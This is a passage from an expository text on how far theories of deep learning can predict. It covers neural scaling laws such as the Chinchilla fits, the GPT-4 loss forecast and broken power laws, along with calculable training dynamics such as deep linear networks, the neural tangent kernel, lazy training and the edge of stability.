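The physicist David Deutsch gives a more general answer in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that good explanations are hard to vary, meaning that changing a detail stops them from explaining what they are supposed to. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter is in the underworld. Anger could replace grief, or another god could replace Demeter, and the myth would still explain winter. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted by 23.4 degrees, so each hemisphere gets more direct sunlight for half the year. The seasons must therefore be opposite in the north and the south. The same explanation applies to Mars, which has a tilt of 25 degrees and has seasons, and to Jupiter, which has a tilt of 3 degrees and almost no seasons. Deutsch calls this ability to apply to other cases "reach", and thinks it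 follows from the content of the explanation, without also assuming that the future will resemble the past.

Deutsch's criterion identifies a real difference between the two friction laws. Blasius could have changed his exponent from −0.25 to −0.24 without changing anything else he believed, whereas Prandtl's logarithm follows from an argument about lengths in the pipe. But Deutsch offers no way to measure how hard an explanation is to vary, and some that are very hard to vary, such as Newton's theory, turn out to be wrong. The criterion is a good guide to which theories deserve a long extrapolation, but it can't show how far they will hold.

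### A checklist for theories of deep learning

These questions apply both to formulas fitted to trained networks and to theories derived from the equations of training.

1. What does the theory predict, and did anyone state the prediction before the result was known?
2. How many orders of magnitude lie between the evidence and the prediction, in which quantity, and what else changes along the way?
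3. Which rival formulas fit the same data, and where do their predictions separate?
4. What has to stay the same for the prediction to hold, and what evidence is there that it does?
5. How many constants did researchers fit, and did they have to refit them for the new conditions?
6. Does the form of the law follow from a mechanism or a derivation, or could someone change it without contradicting anything else?
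7. Can a user calculate the likely error in advance, and at what point does it become too large?

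## Neural scaling laws: predicting the loss of larger models

Training one of the largest language models takes months and costs many millions of dollars, so its developers want a good estimate of the loss before they start. They usually train a series of much smaller networks, fit a formula to the losses, and use it to predict the loss at the planned size. Such a formula is called a neural scaling law. Like Blasius's law for pipe friction, it is a fitted curve, usually a power law.

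### The formula

The most widely used version is

L = L∞ + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

where L is the loss at the end of training, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. For text, researchers count data in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The loss of a language model is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. A network that always gave the right token a probability of one in seven would have a loss of 1.95.

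L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited network size and data. It is above zero for text because nobody can always guess the next word. The term A·N^(−α) is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B·D^(−β) is the extra loss from limited data. Their sum is the reducible loss. The exponents α and β set how quickly each term shrinks as N and D grow.

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula to more than 400 language models at the company DeepMind. They found L∞ = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. DeepMind's largest model at the time, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and had trained on 300 billion tokens. For Gopher the formula gives

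L = 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993

so the shortage of data cost about five times as much as the limited size. With roughly the same compute, they then trained a model called Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.937. Chinchilla did turn out better than Gopher on a large range of tasks.

To find the five constants, researchers train networks of many sizes on varying amounts of data. A program starts from a guess, compares the formula's predictions with the measured losses, and adjusts the constants to reduce the differences. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the logarithms of the losses, so that a 1 per cent error counts the same whether the loss is high or low, and limited the influence of unusual runs. Because the search can settle on a poor solution, they repeated it from many starting points and kept the best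 result. They estimated the uncertainty by refitting the formula to random subsets of the runs.

The fit has to include the floor, L∞, because the loss follows a straight line on logarithmic axes only after L∞ is subtracted. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found that leaving it out can make an exponent less than half its proper value. They also argue that the formula, which adds one term for size and one for data, has little theoretical support and often fits worse than a separate curve for each model size or amount of data. They prefer to train a small neural network to estimate the loss between the measured points. That may well be better for comparing sizes inside the tested range, but it gives less reason to trust a forecast outside it.

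### Kaplan, Hoffmann and the division of compute

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, made these laws widely known in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They reported that the loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Within a wide range, the network's width and depth made little difference.

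Their work also had a practical conclusion, which later turned out to be wrong. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the compute is C ≈ 6ND, and a fixed budget can pay for a larger model or for more data. Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending mostly on size. With ten times the compute, a developer following their fit would make the model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2. The formula above leads to nearly the same result, because minimizing L for a fixed C gives

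N ∝ C^(β/(α+β))

and 0.28/(0.34 + 0.28) is 0.45, close to an equal split. The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter. Gopher and OpenAI's GPT-3 had only one or two, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

*Agentic Large Language Models* attributes the disagreement to Kaplan and colleagues' use of early, unfinished training runs, which favoured larger models trained for fewer steps. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, cite later work that traced it to how the two teams counted parameters, how slowly they raised the learning rate at the start of training, and how carefully they tuned small models.

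Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers, out of their parameter count, N. The table holds about 0.4 per cent of the parameters in GPT-3, but about half in a model with eight layers, a width of 512 and the same vocabulary. Leaving it out therefore makes small models look much smaller than they are, which makes the best model size seem to rise faster with compute. Barkeshli and colleagues were able to reproduce the disagreement in networks with only two layers by including or excluding the table. Excluding it barely changes the parameter count of a large model, but can still distort a forecast for large models that is extrapolated from small ones.

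### The forecast of GPT-4's loss

OpenAI made the best-known advance prediction of this kind for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. According to its technical report, the company fitted a power law with a floor, L = aC^b + c, where L is loss and C is compute, to the losses of models trained in the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results from that run. The final loss, measured on some of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data, was very close to the prediction.

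Four orders of magnitude is a long extrapolation, but outsiders can't assess it properly because OpenAI published a graph without giving GPT-4's size, its compute or the fitted constants. The small models also had the same general design and training method as the large one, so most things stayed fixed.

### Tests with published numbers

Physicists have since run a test that others can check in detail. High-energy particle collisions produce narrow sprays of particles called jets. In *Predict before you train*, Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026) trained transformers to classify about a billion jets, mostly by the process that produced each one. They fitted the formula to 136 combinations of model size and compute, with compute up to 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. They then trained five larger models, the largest with 113 times that maximum.

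| Parameters | Compute (operations) | Predicted loss | Measured loss | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.7807 | 0.7859 | −0.66% |
| 35 million | 3.0 × 10¹⁹ | 0.7732 | 0.7706 | +0.34% |
| 67 million | 5.7 × 10¹⁹ | 0.7678 | 0.7675 | +0.04% |
| 126 million | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 0.7633 | 0.7634 | −0.02% |
| 397 million | 3.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.7567 | 0.7583 | −0.22% |

The measured loss falls by only 3.5 per cent from the smallest to the largest of the five models, so an error below 1 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. A guess that the loss would stay at 0.7859 would have been off by less than 4 per cent. Predicting the size of the drop is a harder test. The formula gives a drop of 0.0240, about 87 per cent of the measured 0.0276, which is still a good result for an extrapolation of two orders of magnitude.

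The constants were much less certain than the forecasts. The size exponent α was estimated at 0.23, with a likely range of 0.14 to 0.29. Any floor from 0 to about 0.2 fitted the data almost equally well, because a change in the floor could make up for a change in β. This uncertainty hardly affects predictions near the measured points, but it matters for estimating how low the loss could eventually go.

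Lourie and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with language models. They fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of up to 268 million. That is about one order of magnitude more parameters, and nearly two orders of magnitude more compute if the data grows in step with the model. Whether a law appeared depended on how thoroughly they tuned the hyperparameters. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each scale, no law was visible. With 64, the law was clear but imprecise, and it predicted the larger models accurately only with 256. Small models need this much tuning because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million.

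They then repeated the fit on independent samples, each with 128 runs at each of the four smallest sizes. The resulting curves agreed near the data but diverged at larger sizes, mainly because the fitted floor varied widely between samples. The choice of floor can even change which of two designs looks better. They compared two places to put a normalization layer, a component that keeps the numbers inside a transformer in a suitable range. The newer design stayed ahead when both shared a floor, but when each had its own fitted floor, the older one was predicted to overtake it at sizes beyond those tested. They sensibly gave more weight to the comparison near the data, where the newer design did better.

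### Laws with bends

A plain power law has one exponent forever, but the friction curve for pipes bends, and loss curves can too. The broken neural scaling law of Ethan Caballero and colleagues allows for this. With one bend it is

L = a + b·x^(−c₀)·[1 + (x/d)^(1/f)]^(−c₁f)

where x is the size, data or compute. When x is much smaller than d, the bracket is almost 1 and the reducible loss falls with exponent c₀. When x is much larger than d, the exponent is c₀ + c₁. The constant f sets how gradual the change is. The price is six constants instead of three, and each further bend adds three more.

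*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several quantities at once, including the learning rate and repeated use of the same data. Its formula gave the best extrapolations on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. On the loss data from the Chinchilla experiments, the formula's typical error was about 0.4 per cent, compared with 1.7 per cent for the simple sum of two terms.

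A bend is only predictable, however, if some of the fitted points are close enough to it. Caballero and colleagues showed this on a task in which a network sees 40 switches and must learn whether the number turned on among a particular 4 is even or odd. The loss hardly moves for the first few hundred steps and then falls. Even when they simulated the scaling law without random noise, as if averaging over infinitely many runs, the fit could not extrapolate past a bend unless some points lay near it. Broken laws can therefore describe a change of regime that has begun to show in the data, but they are of little use for predicting a change before then.

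More flexible formulas don't always predict better. RoboJEPA is a family of networks that predict what a robot's cameras will see after it moves. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) fits four scaling laws to models with 22 million to 2 billion parameters and compares the laws' forecasts for models with 4 and 8 billion.

| Law | Error on real robots (× 10⁻³) | Error in simulation (× 10⁻³) |
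|---|---|---|
| Plain power law | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Power law with a steadily changing exponent | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Broken law, one bend | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Unified law, one bend | 1.4 | 5.7 |

The winning law replaces the fixed exponent with α − γ ln C, so the curve steepens steadily on logarithmic axes. It can't hold at every scale, because with the fitted constants the error would rise with compute below about 10¹⁸ operations, which is less than any budget used in the experiments. The law was also chosen because it did best on the largest models, so those models can no longer serve as an independent test of it, though an even larger model could.

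The choice of law also changed the estimated floor, which in simulation was 0.075 under the plain law and 0.171 under the curved law. The curved law therefore implied that the models were already close to their limit and that further training would improve them much less than the plain law predicted.

Predictions are riskier when the type of model changes than when its size does. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that broken scaling laws used to predict benchmark scores made errors about four times larger on unfamiliar model families than on new runs of familiar ones.

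### How the error grows with distance

Suppose that the reducible loss falls with compute C as C^(−0.05), that the exponent is uncertain by ±0.005, and that the loss at the edge of the fitted range is known exactly. For a model with R times as much compute as at that edge, the predicted reducible loss is then uncertain by a factor of R^0.005.

| Compute beyond the fitted range | Reducible loss remaining | Uncertainty from the exponent |
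|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 71% (68–73%) | about 3.5% |
| 1 million times | 50% (47–54%) | about 7% |
| 1 trillion times | 25% (22–29%) | about 15% |

Zhao and Ren (2026) point out in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* that the error grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the distance extrapolated. Each extra order of magnitude adds only a little over 1 per cent. This is the main reason forecasts of loss can extend so far. A small exponent means that the loss changes slowly, which makes it relatively easy to predict.

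Predicting the compute needed to reach a given loss is much harder than predicting the loss from the compute. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute, which is about a million times for an exponent α of 0.05, 300,000 times for 0.055 and nearly 5 million times for 0.045. This small uncertainty in the exponent changes the compute estimate by a factor of sixteen, but shifts a loss forecast by only a few per cent.

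None of this includes uncertainty in the floor. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reports a new fit to part of Hoffmann and colleagues' data, with a floor of 1.82 instead of 1.69. The original confidence intervals were also implausibly narrow, as they would have required more than 600,000 training runs. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the old and new constants give losses of 1.94 and 1.97. With 1,000 times the parameters and 1,000 times the data, they give 1.72 and 1.83. The gap grows from 2 to 6 per cent, and at the larger scale most of it comes from the difference in floors.

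The error could be much larger if the regime changed, for example because developers ran out of new text or switched to a different kind of data. No calculation based on the fitted exponent can account for this. The figure of 15 per cent at a trillion times the compute assumes that the same power law holds for another twelve orders of magnitude, so it is a minimum. Nobody has tested a scaling law nearly that far beyond the data used to fit it.

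### Why the loss follows a power law

A derivation could give a reason to expect the same exponent at larger scales, as Prandtl's argument about lengths did for pipe friction. Theorists have proposed several candidate derivations.

One explanation is the dimension of the data, meaning the number of independent ways the examples vary. Suppose a network divides its possible inputs into small cells and learns a simple rule for each cell. With d dimensions, halving the width of the cells takes 2^d times as many cells. If the number of cells is proportional to N and the error in each is proportional to its width, the error falls as N^(−1/d). Twenty dimensions would give an exponent of 0.05. Zhao and Ren show that the exponent is larger if the function being learned is smoother, and that it doubles if the loss is the square of the error. The argument explains well why exponents are so small. But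 it gives a limit on the error of one method of approximation, and a deep network may find a better one. It also requires d, which is hard to measure for text.

Another explanation starts from the structure of the task. Perhaps a model has to learn a great many separate facts and skills, some common and most of them rare. Let the skill at rank r in order of frequency occur with probability proportional to r^(−z), and suppose that the network learns it the first time it appears. With D examples, the network will have met the skills up to a rank of roughly D^(1/z). If each missing skill costs loss in proportion to how often it occurs, the loss from all the remaining ones falls as

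D^(−(z−1)/z)

For z = 1.1 the exponent is 0.09, and for z = 1.4 it is 0.29, close to Hoffmann and colleagues' value for data. But a theorist can get almost any exponent below 1 by choosing z. The explanation becomes a prediction only if someone can list the skills and measure z separately.

Superposition is instead a property of the network, which represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap and interfere. The average squared overlap between two random directions in m dimensions is 1/m, so a wider network has less interference. If depth grows in proportion to width, N grows as m³, and if the loss is also proportional to the overlap, the loss falls as N^(−1/3). The exponent of 1/3 is very close to the 0.34 that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted for language models. It matches the particle-physics models less well. Uslu and colleagues also kept width and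 depth in proportion, but their likely range for α only reaches 0.29.

In January 2026, Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether the data has to contain power laws for the loss to follow them. They built a random network of about 8,000 points joined by 50,000 links and generated sequences by moving from point to point, choosing each link at random. Neither the network nor the sequences contained a power law. They then trained two-layer transformers to predict the next point. The loss still followed power laws, with an exponent of about 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for the amount of data. For the amount of data, the power law's squared error was about 24 times smaller than the best exponential curve's.

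This rules out the claim that scaling laws always come from power laws in the data, but it doesn't show where the exponents for language come from. Learning a random walk means estimating a table of probabilities, and simple counting would already reduce the loss in proportion to 1/D. Barkeshli and colleagues also trained models on increasingly simplified versions of English. The exponent for model size changed steadily as the text became simpler, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5. So the data affects the model-size exponent, even if scaling laws don't require a power law in the data.

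Some of these explanations are compatible. Superposition concerns the size term and rare skills mainly the data term, and different explanations could apply to different tasks. But as with Kleiber's law in biology, a matching exponent isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

### Predicting the exponents in advance

Simon and colleagues call predicting scaling exponents before anyone fits them a decisive test of a theory, and conclude that no framework can yet do it robustly across realistic settings. The exponents probably depend mostly on the data, but the architecture and the learning rule may matter too.

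Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, have come closest. Their theory covers models limited by data rather than by size or compute, and it uses two measurable properties of text. The first is that the strength of the relation between two words falls with the distance n between them as n^(−b). The second is that a longer context makes the next token easier to predict, and the uncertainty that more context could still remove falls with the context's length n as n^(−g).

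The derivation has three steps:

1. In a sample of D tokens, random variation hides any relation weaker than about D^(−1/2).
2. The model can therefore use context only up to the distance where n^(−b) equals D^(−1/2), which is n = D^(1/(2b)).
3. If the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance, the remaining loss comes from the context it can't yet use. Putting this value of n into n^(−g) gives a reducible loss proportional to D^(−g/(2b)).

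For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by AI, the researchers measured g = 0.325 and b = 0.88, which predict an exponent of 0.185 ± 0.013. For a set of Wikipedia articles, they measured g = 0.265 and b = 0.94, which predict 0.141 ± 0.025. They trained transformers on growing samples of each text, and the measured exponents agreed with the predictions within the uncertainties over most of the range. The theory also predicts how much data a model needs before it can use context of a given length. When the researchers used this prediction to rescale the learning curves for different lengths, the curves nearly coincided, which is stronger evidence for the theory than a single matching exponent.

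No constant in the theory comes from fitting the loss against the amount of data. But measuring g requires a trained network, because counting every possible passage of text is impossible. Cagnetta and colleagues used the model trained on the most data and checked that other architectures gave similar values. The theory doesn't predict the exponent for model size or the constants that set the actual loss, so developers still need a fit to plan a training run.

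The tests were small by current standards. The usable context reached only a few tens of tokens, while the largest models train on trillions of tokens and can take in more than 100,000 at once. In the Wikipedia articles, the relation between words follows a single power law only up to a distance of about 32 tokens, and Cagnetta and colleagues used only that range. If their theory is right, the scaling exponent for this text should change once a model has enough data to use longer contexts. Researchers could predict this change from the text before anyone trained a model large enough to show it, rather than fitting it to results afterward.

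## Training dynamics that can be calculated from the equations

A fitted scaling law gives the loss at the end of training, but not how the network reached it. Theorists can try to calculate this from the equations of gradient descent, which they know exactly. Nobody can do this in full for a large network, so every calculation simplifies something. Some theorists remove the nonlinearity from the neurons, some make the layers infinitely wide, and some average over the fast oscillations of the parameters.

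### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network is a stack of linear layers with no activation functions between them. No matter how many layers it has, it computes a linear function of its input, which a single layer could also compute. Its training is still nonlinear, because the parameters of different layers multiply one another.

The smallest example has two parameters, a and b, and the output abx. Suppose that the data call for a multiplier of s and that the loss is ½(s − ab)². One step of gradient descent adds ηb(s − ab) to a and ηa(s − ab) to b. If a and b start equal, they stay equal, and for a small learning rate their product u = ab follows

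du/dt = 2ηu(s − u)

where t counts the steps. When u is close to zero, so is its growth, and the loss hardly moves. The growth speeds up as u gets larger and slows down again as u approaches s. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

u(t) = s·e^(2ηst) / (e^(2ηst) − 1 + s/u₀)

where u₀ is the starting value.

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) showed that in larger deep linear networks each component of the task can follow the same curve. A component is a pattern in the inputs that goes with a pattern in the outputs. If the inputs are living things and the outputs are their properties, the strongest component might separate animals from plants, and a weaker one might separate birds from fish. The strength s measures how closely the data link the two patterns.

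Take two components with strengths of 3 and 1, a learning rate of 0.01 and a starting value of 0.001 for each.

| Steps | Strong component (s = 3) | Weak component (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12% learned | 0.7% learned |
| 150 | 73% | 2% |
| 200 | 98% | 5% |
| 300 | 100% | 29% |
| 400 | 100% | 75% |
| 500 | 100% | 96% |

The network learns almost all of the strong component before it makes visible progress on the weak one, because a component's strength, s, appears in the exponent. The time to learn a component is roughly proportional to 1/s. This order results from depth, since a single-layer network trained on the same data would learn the same fraction of each component at every step.

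The exact solution requires uncorrelated inputs and a special starting point at which the components do not interfere. Saxe and colleagues found that the curves were also a good approximation when training started from small random parameters. The curves came close for a network with nonlinear neurons that learned 1,000 features for each of 32 items, but they warned that this agreement was "likely to be problem dependent".

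Simulations had already shown long plateaus followed by sudden improvement, so deriving them was a retrodiction. *Neural networks* (2023) describes another retrodiction, in which deep linear networks roughly reproduced how children divide concepts more finely as they grow up. The time at which a network learns each component is closer to an advance prediction, since a theorist can calculate it from the data before training starts.

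Mainly the predicted order of learning carries over to networks used in practice. Simon and colleagues note that nonlinear networks also often learn simpler functions before more complex ones. But nobody can list the components of a language model's task and their strengths, so the formula can't give the training step at which the model will learn any of them. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) moves a little closer to practice by building a theory of some nonlinear networks out of linear modules.

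### Infinitely wide networks and the tangent kernel

Another way to simplify a network is to keep its nonlinear neurons but replace its dependence on the parameters by a straight-line approximation around their starting values, θ₀:

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

Linearization approximates f, the network's output for the input x, by its starting value plus the sum of each parameter's change multiplied by the matching entry of ∇f, which lists how fast the output changes with each parameter at the start. The approximation is accurate as long as the parameters stay close to where they started. For the network abx, starting at a = b = 1, the linearized output is (a + b − 1)x. If both parameters move to 1.01, the true multiplier of x is 1.0201 and the approximation gives 1.02. If both move to 2, the two values are 4 and 3.

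A very wide network can stay close to its linear approximation during training. Suppose the output is the sum of contributions from n neurons, divided by √n to keep it from growing with width. If every parameter moves by about 1/√n in a helpful direction, the n small changes add up to n × (1/√n) / √n = 1, which is enough to change the output substantially. The error of the approximation depends on the squares of these movements, so it is at most about n × (1/n) / √n = 1/√n, which goes to zero as the width goes to infinity. With 10,000 neurons, each parameter moves by about 0.01 and the error is about 1 per cent or less.

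Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler worked out the consequences in 2018. Training then depends on a single function, the neural tangent kernel:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀)

The kernel measures how much a training step on the example x′ changes the output for x. It changes during training in an ordinary network but stays fixed in the infinite-width limit. In that limit, with one training example, half the squared error as the loss and a small learning rate η, the output error shrinks as e^(−ηKt), where K is the kernel's value for that example and t is the number of steps. With many examples, the errors split into independent patterns, each of which shrinks at its own constant rate.

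Theorists can therefore calculate the whole course of training and the trained network's output for any new input. If they also know the structure of the data, they can calculate the expected error on new examples. Simon and colleagues show such calculations matching experiments. These are predictions in a strong sense because they use no information from a trained network.

The drawback is that the kernel depends only on the network's random starting parameters. The network's features, meaning the quantities its hidden layers compute from an input, hardly change during training. A network that starts without neurons that respond to fur or wheels will not develop them and can only recombine the random features it began with. Simon and colleagues note that because the theory leaves out feature learning, it often overestimates how many examples a real network needs.

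### Lazy and rich regimes

In the lazy regime, a network's loss falls while its parameters and internal features barely change. In the rich regime, the features change substantially. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) showed that a network can train lazily without being wide if its output is multiplied by a large constant α. A parameter change of about 1/α is then enough to produce the required output, and the error from treating the network as linear in its parameters is about α × (1/α)², or 1/α.

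Simon and colleagues reproduce one of these experiments, in which a network with 200 hidden neurons was trained to imitate a smaller network with three. With α = 0.1, the 200 neurons moved a long way and gathered around the directions of the smaller network's three neurons. With α = 30, they hardly moved, yet the loss still fell. The same network can therefore be in either regime, depending on the value of α its designer chooses.

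Chizat and colleagues then tried this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained the image classifier VGG-11 with values of α from 1, the usual setting, to 10 million. Its accuracy on new photographs dropped as α increased and then levelled off. In a second experiment with wider networks, VGG-11 reached 89.7 per cent accuracy with ordinary training and 61.7 per cent in the lazy regime. ResNet, another common design, reached 91.0 and 56.7 per cent.

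Part of this gap is due to slow training rather than feature learning. Parts of the linearized problem trained extremely slowly, so the lazy networks classified only 55 to 61 per cent of their own training photographs correctly. Chizat and colleagues mention a linearized network with a specially designed architecture that reached 77.4 per cent. Even so, lazy training evidently doesn't explain the success of standard image classifiers, and the exact theory doesn't describe them.

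An infinitely wide network can learn features if its output is divided by n instead of √n, because the parameters then have to move further. Researchers use this version of the limit to choose learning rates for large networks, but it is much harder to solve than the lazy version because the features keep changing. The lazy theory may still be useful for fine-tuning (further training a finished language model on a small set of examples), which Simon and colleagues say appears to be nearly linear.

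### The edge of stability

Theorists usually study deep linear networks and the tangent kernel with very small learning rates, but gradient descent behaves differently at the larger rates engineers use.

Consider a loss with the shape of a parabola, L = ½Sx², where S is the curvature. Its slope is Sx, so one step of gradient descent gives

x(t+1) = (1 − ηS)·x(t)

If S is greater than 2/η, the factor 1 − ηS is below −1, and x jumps from one side of the minimum to the other, landing farther away each time. With a learning rate of 0.01, the limit on the curvature S is 200. At a curvature of 190, the factor is −0.9 and x shrinks. At 210, the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps x is more than 100 times its original size. The one-parameter network with the loss (2w − 6)² has a curvature of 8, which is why its training failed at learning rates above 2/8, or 0.25.

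A network's loss curves by different amounts in different directions, and researchers call the largest curvature the sharpness. Textbook theory implied that training could only work if the sharpness stayed below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the sharpness while training networks by full-batch gradient descent, in which every step uses all the training examples. The sharpness rose until it reached 2/η and then stayed at or just above that value. The loss then fluctuated from step to step but kept falling over longer periods.

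They found the same pattern in many architectures, including a small transformer trained on text. When they cut the learning rate partway through a run, which raised the limit from 200 to 300, the sharpness rose again and stopped at the new limit. They also tested gradient descent with momentum, in which each step keeps a fraction β of the previous one. With momentum, the limit for a parabola is (2 + 2β)/η, which is 380 for a learning rate of 0.01 and β = 0.9. The sharpness levelled off at the calculated limit for each setting they tried.

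Avoiding this regime would make training very slow. When one image classifier was trained with extremely small steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Training it at a learning rate low enough to stay stable throughout would have taken at least 16,622 steps, whereas training at a learning rate of 0.16 took 329.

The formula for the limit was old, but it did not imply that the sharpness would rise to 2/η and stay there. Researchers learned this from experiments. Cohen and colleagues credit Stanisław Jastrzębski and co-authors with essentially conjecturing it in 2020, from work on stochastic gradient descent, where each step uses a small random batch of examples. The plateau was therefore predicted in advance, in a sense, though theorists had not derived it.

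The rule is less exact for networks trained on random batches, which includes nearly all networks in use. Their sharpness doesn't always settle, and when it does, nobody can calculate the value from the learning rate and batch size. But larger learning rates and smaller batches still lead to lower sharpness.

### Why training does not blow up

For a parabola, exceeding the limit is fatal, so something in a real network's loss must bring the sharpness back down. A loss with two parameters shows how this can happen:

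L = ½yx² − gy

This is a valley in which x is the distance from the valley floor and y is the curvature across it. The constant g is positive, so the loss falls as y rises, and gradient descent pushes the curvature up. One step gives

x → (1 − ηy)·x and y → y + ηg − ½ηx²

While y is below 2/η, x shrinks and y rises slowly. Once y passes 2/η, x oscillates with growing amplitude. The term ½ηx² then exceeds ηg and brings y back below 2/η, after which the oscillations shrink and the cycle repeats. Since y neither rises nor falls in the long run, the two terms must cancel on average, so x² averages 2g.

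Alex Damian, Eshaan Nichani and Jason Lee identified this mechanism in real networks and named it self-stabilization. When the parameters swing a distance x along the sharpest direction, the gradient there contains the term ½x²∇S, where ∇S is the gradient of the sharpness S. Because of this term, a step down the loss also moves the parameters towards lower sharpness. Earlier analyses left out this effect because they approximated the loss by a parabola, which has constant curvature.

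This was a retrodiction, but it led to a calculation that researchers could test on new runs. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, averaged out the oscillations and kept only their lasting effect. When one direction has reached the limit, the averaged parameters w follow

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

where σ² is the average squared size of the oscillation. Only one value of σ² keeps the sharpness at exactly 2/η, so they could calculate it without fitting anything. In the valley above, this value is 2g.

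In tests on six architectures, the resulting path, called the central flow, usually stayed close to the averaged path of the real training run when both started from the same parameters. It also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the size of the oscillations. It was less accurate at high learning rates and for networks whose activation functions change slope abruptly. At very high learning rates, the real run sometimes diverged, which the central flow never does.

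Those results are advance predictions in that the calculation didn't use the path of the run it was tested on. But Cohen and colleagues took the plateau at 2/η from experiments and built it into the equation. They also have no explanation for why the sharpness rises. According to Simon and colleagues, theorists have proved that it rises in deep linear networks, but have no quantitative explanation for realistic networks.

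### Adaptive and stochastic training

Most large networks train with adaptive methods, which give each parameter its own step size. RMSProp, for example, takes smaller steps for parameters whose recent slopes have been large. Cohen and colleagues derived a central flow for RMSProp, an equation for its averaged path, and found that the method's oscillations steer training towards areas of lower curvature, where it can take larger steps. When they removed this effect from the equation, the path led into areas of higher curvature and the loss fell more slowly. The effect is apparent only from the averaged equation, not from the original method.

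*Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) extended the approach to momentum and to Adam and AdamW, the adaptive methods most common for language models. With standard settings for Adam, its central flow stayed many times closer to the real path than an equation without oscillations did. Each calculation started from the real parameters shortly before the run reached the limit, so it did not cover training from the beginning. In a long run with plain gradient descent, the error grew about tenfold when a second direction reached the limit.

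The calculations take more compute than the training they describe, so they can't be used to replace a training run. This also restricts the tests to small networks. The largest that Regis and Chewi used had about 157,000 parameters, about a millionth as many as GPT-3. Cohen and colleagues expect the approach to work at larger scales because the edge of stability looks much the same in small and large experiments. This argument is reasonable, but it concerns the sharpness, and nobody has tested how accurate the calculated path is at those scales.

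The bigger gap is in stochastic training. The central flow is a single smooth path that the real parameters oscillate around. With random batches, two runs from the same starting point can drift apart, and it isn't clear that one path can describe both. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an equation might predict the loss curve even if it can't predict the parameters.

### The Discretization Hypothesis

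Using an infinitely wide network to study a real one assumes that the two are alike. Simon and colleagues call a broad version of this assumption the Discretization Hypothesis, which holds that most practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinitely large ones. They compare this to solving a partial differential equation numerically. A computer divides continuous space and time into a grid, and the error shrinks as the grid becomes finer. A network's width and depth would correspond to the resolution of the grid.

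If the hypothesis is right, making a network finite saves data, time, memory and compute but typically worsens its performance. It would be wrong if finite size had a general benefit that could not be obtained in any other way. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the hypothesis is unproven and imprecise.

The hypothesis is testable only once someone specifies which quantities go to infinity, and at what relative rates, because different choices give different limits. The lazy limit is a poor model of most networks in use, partly because the curvature of the loss stays fixed, so the sharpness can't rise to the edge of stability. There are also several infinite-depth limits. Dividing each layer's contribution by the depth leads to different solutions from dividing it by the square root of the depth, and it isn't yet clear which limit matters more. If width goes to infinity while the amount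 of data stays fixed, the network can fit its data perfectly, and the limit can't reproduce the scaling laws that link loss to model size.

Simon and colleagues suggest that the learning rate might fit the same pattern, with gradient descent as a coarse approximation of training in infinitely small steps. At the edge of stability, large steps lead to flatter areas that infinitely small steps would not reach, which seems to contradict this hypothesis. But the central flow reproduces this effect in a smooth equation by adding a penalty on sharpness. If adding the same penalty to the loss gave all the benefits of large steps, the steps themselves would only reduce the compute needed, and the hypothesis could still be true. Random batches are harder to explain this way because nobody has yet found an equation that reproduces their effects in general.

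## Hyperparameter transfer: predicting the settings of a large network from a small one

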